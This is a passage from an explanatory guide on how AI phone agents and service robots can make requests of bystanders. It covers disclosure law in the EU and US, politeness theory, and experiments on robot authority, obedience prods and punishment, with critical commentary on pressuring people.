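Almost everyone would follow the robot in a fire, but one person, whose explanation was typical, saw no alternative and said "my only option is to follow". Others invented a role for the robot that made its request sensible. One assumed it was checking whether visitors were allowed in the building, though nobody had said so. Someone who hands over her ID for that reason has agreed to a security check that may not exist, and the robot's owner benefits from her charitable guess.

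People also said they wanted to know where they were going, why the cable had to come out and what would happen to their ID. They suggested signs or emails announcing that robots worked in the building, which would give people notice before they had to decide anything. In a further study, 50 people rated explanations a robot might give. For the ID request, they most often gave the highest rating to background information about how the robot had selected people. For the fire and the cable, they most often preferred that the robot simply repeat the instruction. The differences between scenarios were not statistically significant, but they fit the idea that a request for something private needs more explaining.

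These were imagined encounters, and the results varied a lot with how they were presented. Between 66 and 88 per cent of the video audience would unplug the cable, compared with 32 per cent online, though the two groups also differed. The explanations are more useful than the percentages. Weerawardhana and colleagues even suggest that, when safety depends on instant compliance, it may be expedient to pressure people into feeling they have no choice. This could well raise compliance, but it would do so by removing one of the conditions of consent.

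### Leaving, and complaining afterwards

A guest in a house with a smart speaker can find it hard to opt out, even though the speaker has a mute button, because the device belongs to the host. Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, interviewed 17 smart speaker users and 17 non-users. They found that owners rarely used the privacy controls, and that tensions arose between the main user, other members of the household and visitors. Yao, Basdeo and colleagues (2019) asked 18 people in group sessions to design privacy protections for bystanders in smart homes. Some of the designs needed the owner's cooperation, but bystanders could use others on their own.

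Both studies are about devices that listen, but the same difficulty arises with devices that give instructions. When the speaker asks the owner of the blue car to move it, the guest can ignore the speaker more easily than he can ask his host to silence it. An opt-out is weak if it requires a favour from the principal. The guest should be able to stop the device from addressing him by saying "stop" to it himself, even if he can't change any other setting.

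Hanging up is easy, but it ends only one call. Kelley Drye's *Important Robocall Regulatory Updates* describes a US rule, adopted in 2024, that lets people withdraw consent to calls and texts by any reasonable method that clearly expresses the wish. This is a good standard for agents in general. A worker who says "don't ring here again" has been clear enough, and the company should not make her confirm it on a form.

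Complaining is harder, because a bystander often can't find out which system acted or who ran it. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public artifacts and found a clear way to contest an action in only one. They did not count a feedback form with no documented review behind it. They classified 28 of the others as partial, 31 as unclear and three as lacking a route. By contrast, 37 of the 63 clearly described monitoring or traces of what the agent did, though the sample probably overstates how common such records are because they picked artifacts with plenty of technical detail. Bystanders also can't use these records if only developers can open them.

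Shi and DiFranzo think an affected outsider may need only four pieces of information: the action that involved her, the authority the agent claimed, the organisation responsible and a way to get a correction. A reference number could link these to the company's log without showing her the rest of the diner's plans for the evening. The log should be limited too, because recording every worker in full "for accountability" imposes on them further.

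### Children, staff and people who cannot leave

Telling people that an AI is addressing them and that they can decline only helps if they can use that information. A seven-year-old who picks up her father's phone may understand "I'm an AI" and still believe she has to obey a confident adult voice. Simpler wording helps her understand what is speaking but doesn't make her able to judge the request. An agent that has probably reached a child should ask for an adult, without asking the child for information, and end the call if none is there, unless it needs to warn of immediate danger.

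The restaurant worker can hang up, but her manager may have told her to answer every call. Only the owner can opt the restaurant out, and the owner may want the bookings and won't be taking the calls. The agent's company therefore has to protect her in other ways, such as avoiding busy hours, asking only a question she can answer from the bookings screen, and accepting "not now" without treating the restaurant as unresponsive. If a refusal lowers the restaurant's place in the company's search results, she can't say no without harming the business.

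A patient in bed or a prisoner in a cell can't walk away from a robot, and neither can someone who lives with a speaker owned by a controlling partner. They must be able to make the machine leave or go silent. Where that is impossible, the organisation should give much less weight to a lack of objections, ask less of these people, and have someone outside the chain of command hear complaints.

### The law in December 2026

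The EU has the clearest duty to disclose. Article 50(1) of its AI Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that postponed much of the Act, did not change this duty. According to *You Talkin to Me?*, a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the only Article 50 duty the package delayed was the machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market by 2 August. That extension ended on 2 December.

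The Act does not mention agents by name, but the European Commission (2026) applies it to them in guidelines published on 20 July, including when they deal with people other than their users. The Commission expects agents to disclose both their artificial nature and "the person on whose behalf they are acting". The diner has no duties as a deployer if he uses the service purely privately, but the company that provides it still has its own duty.

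The guidelines are also specific about timing and wording:

- The information must come at the first interaction at the latest, which rules out the late disclosure that worked better for the sales chatbot.
- On the phone, the Commission recommends a spoken statement at the beginning. A tone isn't enough by itself.
- A generic word such as "assistant" isn't enough either. AKOS's *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, from the Slovenian regulator, gives "I am a digital assistant" as an example of what not to rely on.
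- The system must disclose what it is when someone asks, or when she seems confused about it. Developers' own honesty rules often say much the same.
- Where children may be involved, the notice must be one they can understand.

A provider can skip the notice if the AI is obvious, but the European Commission limits this exception to cases where an average person in the likely audience would have almost no doubt. A delivery robot's visible machinery makes the exception easier to meet. But hospitals also contain children and confused patients, and the Commission says providers cannot rely on the exception where the interaction is less obvious to such groups. A visitor also can't tell whose robot it is just by seeing it, and Article 50 of the Act gives her no right to make it go away. Article 85 lets her complain to a national authority about a breach, but a badly timed request does not breach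 Article 50 if the AI has been disclosed.

US federal law is stricter about permission but weaker on disclosure. In February 2024 the FCC, the federal telephone regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Callers using them need prior express consent unless the call is for an emergency or exempt, and must identify whoever is responsible for the call, according to JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions*. The consent requirement chiefly covers mobile and home numbers. It mostly doesn't apply to a restaurant's landline, but many small restaurants answer on the owner's mobile, and a caller can't tell from a published number which kind it is.

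A call can identify the caller without disclosing that an AI is speaking. In August, the FCC (2024) proposed rules that would have required callers to disclose AI-generated calls. The Supreme Court decided in June 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, that district courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act, so a court could decide for itself how the Act applies to AI voices. Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reported in October that the agency was considering a waiver to let political groups use artificial voices in unsolicited calls to mobile phones. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* reports a revision that could matter to an agent that calls only to ask a question. A developer should get advice on the current text of the rules before placing any calls.

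State bot laws mostly protect customers. California's law, in force since July 2019, prohibits passing off a bot as human online to deceive people into a purchase or influence their vote. Utah's 2024 law, amended in 2025, requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks, and requires some licensed professions to disclose it without being asked in high-risk dealings. A 2025 Maine law prohibits using a chatbot in trade in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless the business gives clear notice.

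In the restaurant call, the customer is the one with the agent, and the person who needs to be told is an employee of the business. As enacted, these three laws probably do little for her, and in much of the US she may have no legal right to be told that the caller is an AI. A designer should have the agent give her the EU notice wherever she works, because it takes only a few seconds and the reasons for giving it are the same whether the listener is a customer or an employee.

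### An opening for the restaurant call

Half past seven on a Friday is a terrible time to ring a restaurant, so the agent should check the diner's email for a confirmation before dialling. The call is justified only because his table may be for tonight. If he were choosing between two dates next week, it could wait for a quiet afternoon.

Suppose it finds nothing. Pellbrook is an invented company that runs the agent, and Martin Hale is the diner.

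> "Hello, I'm an AI, not a person, calling from Pellbrook for your customer Martin Hale. He isn't sure whether he booked for tonight or tomorrow. Could you check? If you're busy, you can say so or hang up, and his booking will stay as it is."

At 150 words a minute, this takes about 18 seconds.

The agent's first line is the notice. The agent says "AI" before making the request, and adds "not a person" because she may otherwise mistake a natural voice in a loud room for a person's. It names Pellbrook, the organisation she can hold responsible, and Martin Hale, the person she would be helping. If Pellbrook records calls, the agent has to say so in this line, and the company needs to check whether local law requires her agreement.

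In the second line, the agent gives the reason and asks her only to look up one name and say one word. It doesn't ask her to read out the booking, because she can't verify who is calling and the details might include a phone number or the names of other guests. "Could you" is a real request, since the agent has no authority over her.

The third line explains how to decline. Hanging up on a customer may feel risky to someone at work, so the agent tells her what will happen to the booking if she does. The promise has to be true, so Pellbrook must not cancel the table, mark the restaurant down or have another agent ring two minutes later.

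The agent can wait until the end of the call to explain how to complain. It then gives a reference number and says that a person at Pellbrook answers the phone number on her screen. If she hangs up early, she still has the phone number, so it must accept calls. If she is willing to help but doesn't want to reveal a booking to a voice she can't identify, the agent should suggest that she send the date to the contact details already on the booking.

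## Choosing the words and the tone

When the voice agent asks the restaurant worker "Could you check?", it uses the form most English speakers would choose for a small favour from a stranger. It could have said "Check his booking" or "He can't remember which night he booked", and she would probably still have known what it wanted. *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) gives the best-known explanation of why people choose one form over another. Robotics researchers use this explanation more than any other theory of politeness, according to *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues, 2024).

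### Face and the weight of a request

Brown and Levinson start from the concept of "face", the image of themselves that people want others to respect. Negative face is the wish to act without interference, and positive face is the wish for approval. Almost any directive threatens negative face because it presses someone to do something they hadn't planned. An open refusal threatens the face of the person who asked, so both sides benefit from softer wording.

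The weight of the threat, W, is a sum:

W = D + P + R.

D is the social distance between the speaker and the hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how big an imposition the act counts as in their culture. As the weight rises, speakers move down this list:

- A blunt instruction: "Take the next lift."
- Positive politeness, which treats the hearer as a friend: "Grab the next one, will you, Sam?"
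- Negative politeness, which admits the interference and leaves a way out: "Sorry to trouble you, but could you take the next lift?"
- A hint, which the speaker can deny was a request: "These medicines are late already."
- Silence.

Suppose, using invented scores and cut-offs, that each factor runs from 1 to 5 and a P of 3 means the two people are equals. The speaker should be blunt if the total is 5 or less, friendly if it is 6 to 8, and deferential if it is 9 to 11. At 12 or 13 the speaker should hint, and above 13 the speaker should say nothing.

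| Who asks whom to give up the lift | D | P | R | Total | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senior nurse asks a junior porter | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Blunt |
| A porter asks another porter | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | Friendly |
| A porter asks a visitor | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | Deferential |
| A porter asks a visitor on crutches while the other lift is broken | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Hint |
| A robot asks a visitor | 5 | ? | 2 | 7 + P | Depends on P |

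The sum describes how people talk, which isn't always how they should. The porter's hint to the visitor on crutches is very polite, but he shouldn't ask this of her at all. An agent would do better to set a limit on R and make no request above it.

### What rank a machine should speak from

If P is 1, 3 or 5, the robot's total is 8, 10 or 12. The designer's view of the robot's rank is therefore enough to determine whether the robot is friendly, is deferential or only hints.

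P should be 5 by default, and lower only on matters where somebody with authority has given the robot standing. A hospital might argue for 1 because it runs the building and the robot is doing its work, but the robot has no standing to speak with the hospital's rank unless the hospital has reserved the lift. A default of 3 would also be too low, because it would put the robot level with a porter. The porter does the same job, but he is the visitor's equal because he is a person with plans and pride of his own, not because he delivers medicines.

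Under the theory, the robot should hint when the total is 12, but this is poor guidance for a machine. People hint partly to protect themselves from an open refusal. A robot loses nothing when a visitor refuses, so it can ask openly and let her refuse openly. Kaptelinin and colleagues report an objection that "face" is too strong a concept for interactions with computers, and reply that it suits social robots better than websites. The objection matters little here, because a request can threaten the visitor's face whether or not the robot has one.

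### An appeal and a command at the lift

Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) staged almost exactly this conflict in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*. In June 2023 they showed 335 adults online videos of a computer-generated humanoid robot delivering food in a high-rise block. Participants were asked to imagine being in a hurry, with heavy shopping, at a lift with room for either them or the robot. The robot either appealed ("Would you please let me go first?") or commanded ("Let me go first!"), and in both versions it added that the food would get cold. When the robot took the lift, participants actually had to wait 30 seconds.

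Beforehand, some participants read that the robot would give priority to humans and behave submissively. Others read that it would not always give way and would behave in a dominant manner. After they had chosen whether to let it go first, the robot either took the lift or waited, regardless of their choice. The researchers left out the case of a robot that people expect to be dominant but that waits, so there were six groups. These are the shares who said they would let the robot go first:

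| What participants expected and then saw | Appeal | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Expected it to go first, and it did | 83% | 65% |
| Expected it to wait, and it did | 68% | 50% |
| Expected it to wait, but it went first | 62% | 56% |

In an earlier round, when the robot said nothing, between 34 and 48 per cent of each group gave way. Asking clearly helps.

Babel and colleagues found no significant difference in compliance between the appeal and the command in any of the three comparisons, and concluded that politeness made the robot more acceptable but not more effective. The claim about effectiveness seems too strong. The appeal did better every time, by 18, 18 and 6 points, and with fewer than 60 people in each group, a significance test can easily miss real differences of that size.

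The results for acceptance were clearer. Participants found the robot more acceptable, polite and trustworthy when it appealed to them than when it commanded them, and they felt less reactance towards it. They also accepted the robot less when it took the lift than when it waited, and a polite request did not make up for its pushing in unexpectedly. The wording hardly mattered to participants who wanted the lift themselves and expected the robot to wait, but saw it override their answer and go in. Their reactance averaged 5.6 after the appeal and 5.5 after the command, compared with 2.4 and 3.1 among people who had meant to give way.

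Some of the 83 per cent who let the robot go first may have been predicting what it would do rather than doing it a favour. They had just read that the robot might not give way, and people who read this put the chance of its going first at 75 per cent on average. A hospital could probably raise compliance in the same way by putting up signs that its robots push in, because the signs would make refusal look pointless. Babel and colleagues suggest that people may have to change how they think about service robots, and perhaps grant them higher status, but they also say that a person should perhaps always be able to decline without fearing consequences such as shame.

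The study also supports a high value for P. Asked what role the robot had, 41 per cent of participants chose machine, 30 per cent assistant, 16 per cent tool and 12 per cent servant. Only two people chose colleague. In three of the six groups, significantly more participants said they would give way to a human courier who behaved identically than to the robot, although they had seen the robot and only imagined the courier.

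### Authority, height and menace

A designer can also try to raise compliance by changing how the machine presents itself. In 2021 Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat published an experiment in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, took 32 volunteers through simple tasks such as memorising a sequence. According to the University of Toronto, where they worked, Pepper acted as the experimenter in charge for some volunteers and as a human experimenter's helper for others. It offered money for right answers in one round and took money away for wrong ones in another. Pepper was generally less persuasive as the authority than as the helper, and men seemed especially resistant to it. Saunderson suggests that people who have no relationship or shared identity with robots find it hard to see one as a legitimate authority.

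Threatening movements didn't appear to help a robot redirect people in a field experiment that researchers in Sydney published in 2018. On two Sunday afternoons they parked a PR2, a large two-armed robot, in front of the exit of a public building. It told people that the exit was closed and to use another one 30 metres away. When it only spoke and held a sign, 29 of 37 people (78 per cent) went to the other exit. In another version it had no sign, but it rose up and spread its arms at anyone who kept coming, and 29 of 48 people (60 per cent) complied. People also rated this version as more aggressive. The missing sign may explain some of the difference in compliance, and a gap of 18 percentage points between groups this small could be chance.

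Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, measured real behaviour with a much plainer machine, a table on wheels. It rolled up to 44 students who thought their experiment was over and offered them a tablet with 300 optional questions. They answered 133 on average when the table was 95 centimetres high and 81 when it was 132 centimetres high, a difference that only just reached the usual threshold for significance. Students also felt less discomfort with the shorter table. Taller people tend to be more persuasive, so a designer who copied the human pattern would have chosen the less effective height.

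In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2025), Chang, Rea and colleagues tried to give the robot Pepper an air of authority without a title or a threatening manner. They had it chat freely, pause for varying lengths of time before replying, vary its path and comment on things happening behind it. In Taiwan, 942 people watched videos of either this robot or a more mechanical one, then said whether they would grant four requests, including walking Pepper to its charger and donating 1,000 yen.

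People who watched the elaborate Pepper agreed to 3.53 requests on average, compared with 3.42 for the mechanical one, or about one extra yes for every nine people. But they sensed less authority in it (3.87 against 4.09 out of 7), so the extra agreement didn't come from the impression of authority that the researchers set out to create. By the paper's count, more than 95 per cent of each group said they would donate. People would probably be less generous if the money were their own and the robot were in front of them.

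### Why the experiments disagree

*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) briefly reviews this research and describes the findings on robot authority as mixed. The findings conflict partly because the requests being compared have little in common.

Whether politeness helps may depend partly on who benefits. The studies that Kaptelinin and colleagues review suggest that it helps when a robot asks for a favour, such as priority at a lift or a way through a crowd. Polite robots do no better when they encourage people through their own boring or strenuous tasks. This may be because someone doing exercises for a bad knee may want a firm coach, while a visitor gains nothing from a robot firmly telling her to give up the lift. Most requests that agents make of bystanders benefit somebody else, so the studies of favours are the better guide. The 2025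 review also cites a finding that compliance rose when a robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task. A cheerful voice may suit a questionnaire but sound out of place when the robot is carrying urgent medicines.

The setting matters too. Saunderson and Nejat's volunteers had signed up for an experiment and expected to follow instructions. The same was true of people in the obedience experiments where a robot keeps urging them to continue. The people leaving the building in Sydney had not agreed to anything and could walk around the robot, so their position is much closer to a bystander's.

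Finally, it is easier to say you will help than to help. In *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans*, Alarifi, Silaghi and Rahil had a small humanoid robot called NAO ask 45 passers-by on a Florida campus to open a door. Even the most successful wording got only 8 out of 15 people to do it, though opening a door takes a few seconds. In the street study *Peek into the ‘White-Box’*, passers-by stepped in to help an uncertain robot 29 times in 15.5 hours. A designer who needs to know how many visitors will give up a lift should count them at the lift, because a video survey will probably give too high a figure.

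### "Stopping" or "walk"

A driver can make eye contact with a pedestrian or wave her across. A self-driving car might use a display instead, and engineers have had to choose whether it should tell people what to do ("walk") or what the car is about to do ("stopping").

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) technical report 23049, *Road Vehicles* (2018), describes guidance to other road users as "not recommended at this point in time". Vehicles currently signal their own state and plans, for example with brake lights and indicators, and do not direct anybody else. An instruction may be wrong, or may be right about the car giving it but not about another car overtaking it. Israel and Sweden have run campaigns asking drivers not to wave pedestrians across, after accidents in which drivers beckoned schoolchildren into the path of cars in the next lane. ISO is more favourable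 to displays of intention, because an automated car has planned its next move and can report it reliably.

This reasoning applies to any agent that moves among people. The car has much better information about its own plan than about the road. "Stopping" describes only that plan and leaves the pedestrian to check the next lane, whereas "walk" also implies that the lane is clear.

Instructions are not always easier to understand, either. *To Walk or Not to Walk* (2017) tested a range of displays on 200 people. For 8 of the 20 designs that meant "walk", more than half of participants found the message unclear or took it to mean "don't walk". A single word can also be ambiguous about whom it refers to, as when "Stop" on the front of a car might describe the car or instruct the pedestrian. Eisma, Reiff and colleagues (2021) tested how a message's perspective affects the decision to cross.

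But a display of intention is dangerous when it is wrong. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, put 60 people in a walk-in simulator, where each faced an approaching car 50 times. A pulsing band of light meant that the car was giving way. The light was accurate for the first 36 trials. On the 37th, it came on but the car kept going at 30 miles an hour, and 35 per cent of participants walked onto the road. Nobody had told them to walk, but they had learned to watch the light instead of the car, which is overtrust.

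People don't seem to stay wary for long after such a failure. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, tested 18 people in virtual reality and showed one group faulty displays, such as a green walking figure on a car that kept its speed. Trust dropped sharply but recovered straight afterwards, according to a summary by Kaleefathullah and colleagues. The designer therefore has to prevent the false signal, for instance by lighting the display only when the brakes are working. The newer design guidance in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025) has a section on coordinating messages with the vehicle's motion.

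A hospital robot can use the same approach. If it says "I'll wait for the next lift" and then waits, the visitor can decide what to do. But if it says "I am entering the lift now" and won't stop for her, it has given her a command, phrased as a statement of intention, without having to justify it.

### Reactance and rudeness

The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced reactance in 1966 to explain why people sometimes resist something because someone is pushing it on them. When people feel that a freedom they care about is threatened, they want to restore that freedom, and the simplest way is to do the opposite of what they were told. Babel and colleagues measured the feelings involved in reactance, such as anger, and the thoughts that go with them. Reactance was highest when a robot that people expected to wait gave a command and then took the lift, and lowest when the robot asked politely and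 waited.

An agent can reduce the threat by saying that the person may refuse. Guéguen and Pascual (2000) found that strangers were more willing to give someone bus fare when the request ended with a reminder that they were free to accept or refuse, so mentioning the choice doesn't necessarily reduce compliance. An agent could misuse this finding by giving the reminder because it works and then continuing to press people who refuse, so the reminder belongs in the request only if the agent will accept a refusal.

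Some bystanders will be rude to the robot first. Kaptelinin and colleagues had 24 students sit beside a customer, played by a researcher, while a robot waiter served them. The students generally disliked an impolite robot but found its behaviour fairer and more justifiable when the customer had insulted it. This is weak support for letting a hospital robot answer back, because the customer had come to be served, whereas a hospital visitor who snaps at a robot may just be tired of machines interrupting her.

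### Politeness that hides the request

Designers who worry about reactance can overdo the politeness. "I really don't want to inconvenience anyone, and it's completely up to you, but if it happened to suit you" takes several seconds to say before the visitor hears the robot's request. A hint is shorter, but she has to work out what it means.

Alarifi and colleagues tested three wordings at their door. The robot asked politely ("Can you open the door, please?"), asked with a joke about the passer-by's height, or hinted ("I cannot reach the door and it is blocking my way"). The polite request got 8 of 15 people to help, the joke 7 and the hint 4. The differences were not significant, and each wording was used on a different day. But only 66 per cent of people who heard the hint thought it was clear, compared with 80 per cent for the polite request and 94 per cent for the joke.

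Hinting may not even sound more polite. In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests*, Blum-Kulka (1987) asked Hebrew and English speakers to rate different ways of making a request, and they rated conventional forms such as "could you" the most polite, ahead of hints. She suggested that speakers seem less polite when people have to work too hard to find out what they want. Hints are also awkward to refuse, because the hearer has to turn down something nobody has asked for.

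A sad face can similarly hide a request's merits. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) compared three ways for a street robot to get help: a plain spoken request, an emotional expression and a playful invitation. The researchers included emotional expressions because they are good at arousing empathy. However, a robot that looks miserable is asking people to help out of pity when only a delivery is at stake. The study's plain request was "I am stuck" with "Please push me out of this spot". A passer-by learns from those ten words what is wrong and what she is being asked to do, and can judge the request on its merits.

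### Politeness in other languages

R in Brown and Levinson's sum already depends on culture, but critics have also questioned the rest of the theory. Matsumoto (1988) argued that negative face fits Japanese poorly because Japanese speakers use polite forms largely to acknowledge their place in relation to others. A robot in Osaka might apologise to a visitor for interfering and still be rude if it used the wrong verb endings.

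Kaptelinin and colleagues report that, in cross-cultural studies, the politeness people prefer from robots correlates with what they prefer from each other. Designers can therefore start by asking local people how a porter would phrase the request to a stranger, instead of translating an English sentence. They then need to test the wording on a machine, as the rolling table showed. The experiments in this section can't show how much culture matters, because the English speakers at Babel's lift and the Taiwanese viewers of Chang's videos faced different requests from different robots.

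### Four things to put into the words

A request to a bystander should normally contain four things, in this order.

1. The act. The agent names one thing that she can do now, in a conventional form such as "could you". It comes first because she may stop listening, or the lift doors may close.
2. The reason. It should be the real one and mention whoever benefits. Of the 26 people who didn't help NAO with the door, 19 said they would have liked more information about its abilities or next actions, compared with 6 of the 19 who did help. They may have been excusing themselves afterwards, but a short reason costs little.
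3. The cost. The agent says how long the act will take or what else it involves, if she can't see this for herself. If it doesn't know, it says so or leaves the figure out, because a false "two minutes" gets her agreement to something else.
4. The freedom to refuse. The agent says what it will do if she declines, which is more useful to her than "no pressure".

For urgent medicines, the hospital robot might say:

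> "Could you take the next lift, please? I'm carrying medicines for a patient upstairs. The wait should be about two minutes. If you'd rather stay, I'll wait."

This takes about 11 seconds. If there is less time, the robot can keep the first two sentences and show the rest by standing clear of the doorway.

If the hospital has reserved the lift and told the robot to enforce this, the last sentence would be false. The robot can instead say, without raising its voice, "This lift is reserved for deliveries until noon, so please take the next one," which is honest and civil.

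If the robot detects crutches or knows that the other lift is out of order, it drops the request and says, "I'll take the next one."

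## What to do when the person refuses or ignores the agent

A person might not do what an agent asks for many reasons. Suppose a hospital robot asks a visitor to get out of a lift and take the next one, and she stays where she is. She may have decided to stay, but she may also have earphones in, speak no English, doubt that a robot should be telling her where to stand, or be in too much pain to wait another two minutes. The robot will give up on people who would have helped if it treats all of these as refusals, and will keep asking people who have already said no if it treats them all as misunderstandings.

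| What the agent sees or hears | What it should do next |
|---|---|
| An explicit no, such as "I'm staying", a shake of the head or hanging up | Accept it. Only a relevant fact she hasn't heard can justify asking again. |
| Silence | Ask once more, clearly. If she still says nothing, treat it as a no. |
| Signs that she hasn't heard or understood, such as "Sorry?" | Repeat the request in plainer words, in another language or on a screen. |
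| Doubt, such as "Who says so?" | Answer the question, say how she can check, and give her time to do it. |
| Inability, such as "I can't" or a pair of crutches | Drop the request. |

An agent rarely needs to know why someone has refused. If the visitor says "I can't", she may have a bad hip or may be refusing politely, and the robot should drop the request either way. Asking why would make her justify herself to a machine.

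Silence is harder to interpret. On the phone, it may mean that the restaurant worker has gone to find the bookings screen, so a voice agent should wait longer than a robot at a lift before speaking again. A visitor who has clearly heard the robot and says nothing is probably refusing in the easiest way. Treating her silence as a no does little harm even if she didn't mean it as one, because she can still step out.

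A person who doubts the agent is often being sensible. Fraudsters tend to answer "How do I know who you are?" by insisting that there is no time to check. If honest agents do the same, fraudsters will be harder to spot.

### What happens when a machine keeps asking

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. When they objected, the experimenter answered with increasingly firm prompts, known as prods, and many volunteers continued. Robotics researchers have since used similar prods, mostly with much milder tasks.

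Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, asked people to rename computer files for up to 80 minutes. Two of the team describe the procedure in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). The researchers told participants three times that they could leave whenever they felt they had done enough. The experimenter was an actor in a lab coat for half the participants and Nao, a 58-centimetre robot with a child-like voice, for the other half. Anyone who tried to quit heard "Please continue. We need more data", and anyone who insisted heard three more prods, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." The session ended early only if the person still refused after all four. If they went back to work and later tried to quit again, the prods restarted from the first.

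With the human, 86 per cent of participants stayed to the end, compared with 46 per cent with Nao. People argued with the robot and offered it compromises, and some said afterwards that they had carried on even though they thought it might be broken. A follow-up, *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, tried robots with different bodies and found no clear difference between them. Again, about half of people continued after saying they wanted to stop.

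*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring et al., 2021) measured how long people keep complying when pressed to continue a task. Participants practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images until they felt ready for a test. The first four times they asked to move on, a human or robot coach urged them to keep practising. The screen showed invented scores just above the pass mark, so participants had good reason to think they were ready. The coach's last prompt called their performance sufficient but said it was "absolutely essential" to continue.

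After first asking to stop, civilians carried on for an average of 21.5 minutes with a human coach and 9.7 minutes with a robot. Air force cadets, who are used to taking orders, carried on for 27.6 minutes with a human and 9.3 with a robot. Baxter, a robot about six feet tall, did no better with the cadets than a modified Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner. Only two of the 40 civilians with a robot coach ignored it from the start.

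Two newer experiments, both from Poland, found a smaller gap between obedience to a robot and obedience to a human. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, repeated the file-renaming task with Pepper. According to SWPS University, where they work, the robot or human verbally encouraged participants who showed signs of reluctance, such as pausing for more than ten seconds. Obedience was 63 per cent with the robot and 75 per cent with the human. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot*, repeated Milgram's shock procedure, with a professor instructing 20 people and a robot another 20. Science in Poland reports that experimenters may now repeat this procedure only up to the tenth button, labelled 150 volts, and that 90 per cent of participants followed every instruction. The researchers found no difference between professor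 and robot, but with so few people and almost everyone obeying, they could easily have missed one.

| Experiment | Measure | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cormier and colleagues | Renamed files to the end | 86% | 46% |
| Maj and colleagues | Obeyed while renaming files | 75% | 63% |
| Haring and colleagues, civilians | Time after first asking to stop | 21.5 min | 9.7 min |
| Haring and colleagues, cadets | Time after first asking to stop | 27.6 min | 9.3 min |

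These people were research volunteers, so a designer can't use the figures to predict what a hospital visitor will do. But the experiments suggest that telling someone she is free to refuse gives her little protection if the agent presses her after she does. Cormier's participants knew from the start that they could leave, and many pointed this out to the robot while they argued with it, yet they kept renaming files.

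People who comply under pressure may also do the task badly. People supervised by the robot Pepper renamed 224 files on average, compared with 355 under a human, and took 82 seconds per file instead of 23. In a study by Haring and colleagues, however, participants found targets just as accurately for a robot coach. Still, a restaurant worker who checks a booking only to get rid of a caller may well read out the wrong night.

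### Robots that scold and punish

Pedestrians have not chosen to deal with a robot and can keep walking. In *Stop Doing it!*, Mizumaru and colleagues (2019) studied how a robot should approach people who use their phones while walking. They first recorded how a guard approached people to tell them off and how he approached them for a friendly purpose. When telling people off, the guard walked slightly faster (1.3 metres per second instead of 1.1) and took a short cut at the end. Significantly more people complied when a robot copied this approach than when it used the friendly one.

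Even so, many people ignore a robot that tells them off. In *Stop Ignoring Me!*, Schneider, Kanda and colleagues had a robot admonish 160 pedestrians in a shopping mall for the same habit, and about half ignored it. Interviews with 19 of them suggested that people justified ignoring the robot by telling themselves the matter was trivial. The researchers then gave the robot a strategy to counter this excuse, and significantly fewer of the next 167 people ignored the robot.

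A mall can reasonably ask people not to walk into each other, and it can assign a robot to tell them. A robot that uses the guard-like approach for this is being truthful about its role. A delivery robot that used it to clear a path for a parcel would be posing as a guard to get a favour. The counter-strategy carries a similar risk, because many of the requests agents make are trivial, and a passer-by who thinks so may be right.

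A robot could also punish people who refuse. Jois and Wagner (2021), in *What Happens When Robots Punish?*, fitted 40 people with a plywood exoskeleton that could lock their arms, and had them sort coloured chips under time pressure. When participants made a mistake or were too slow, a recorded voice told them to stop because they were being punished, and they were supposed to wait ten seconds. The exoskeleton also locked in one of the two rounds. Half the participants knew that the machine was deciding when to punish them, and half knew that the experimenter was operating it.

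Participants fully accepted their punishments in 30 of 40 rounds under the human and 21 of 40 under the robot. They also made about two more mistakes per round under the robot. Each person played two rounds, so the 80 rounds were not all independent. The sensors misread about one chip in 40, so some people were punished for mistakes they hadn't made. The participants had at least agreed to the rules and were being paid, unlike a visitor in a lift.

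*Castigation by Robot* argues that authority often depends on the ability to punish, so robots in roles of authority must be able to punish too. This may be true of a robot prison guard, but it is a reason to be careful about creating such a role. It doesn't justify punishment by a delivery robot, which usually has no authority to protect. If a hospital reserves a lift for a robot and a visitor refuses to leave, hospital staff can deal with her.

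### How persuasive an agent can now be

Most of the robots in these experiments had only a few fixed lines. An agent built on a current language model can answer every objection with a new argument, and it doesn't get tired or embarrassed.

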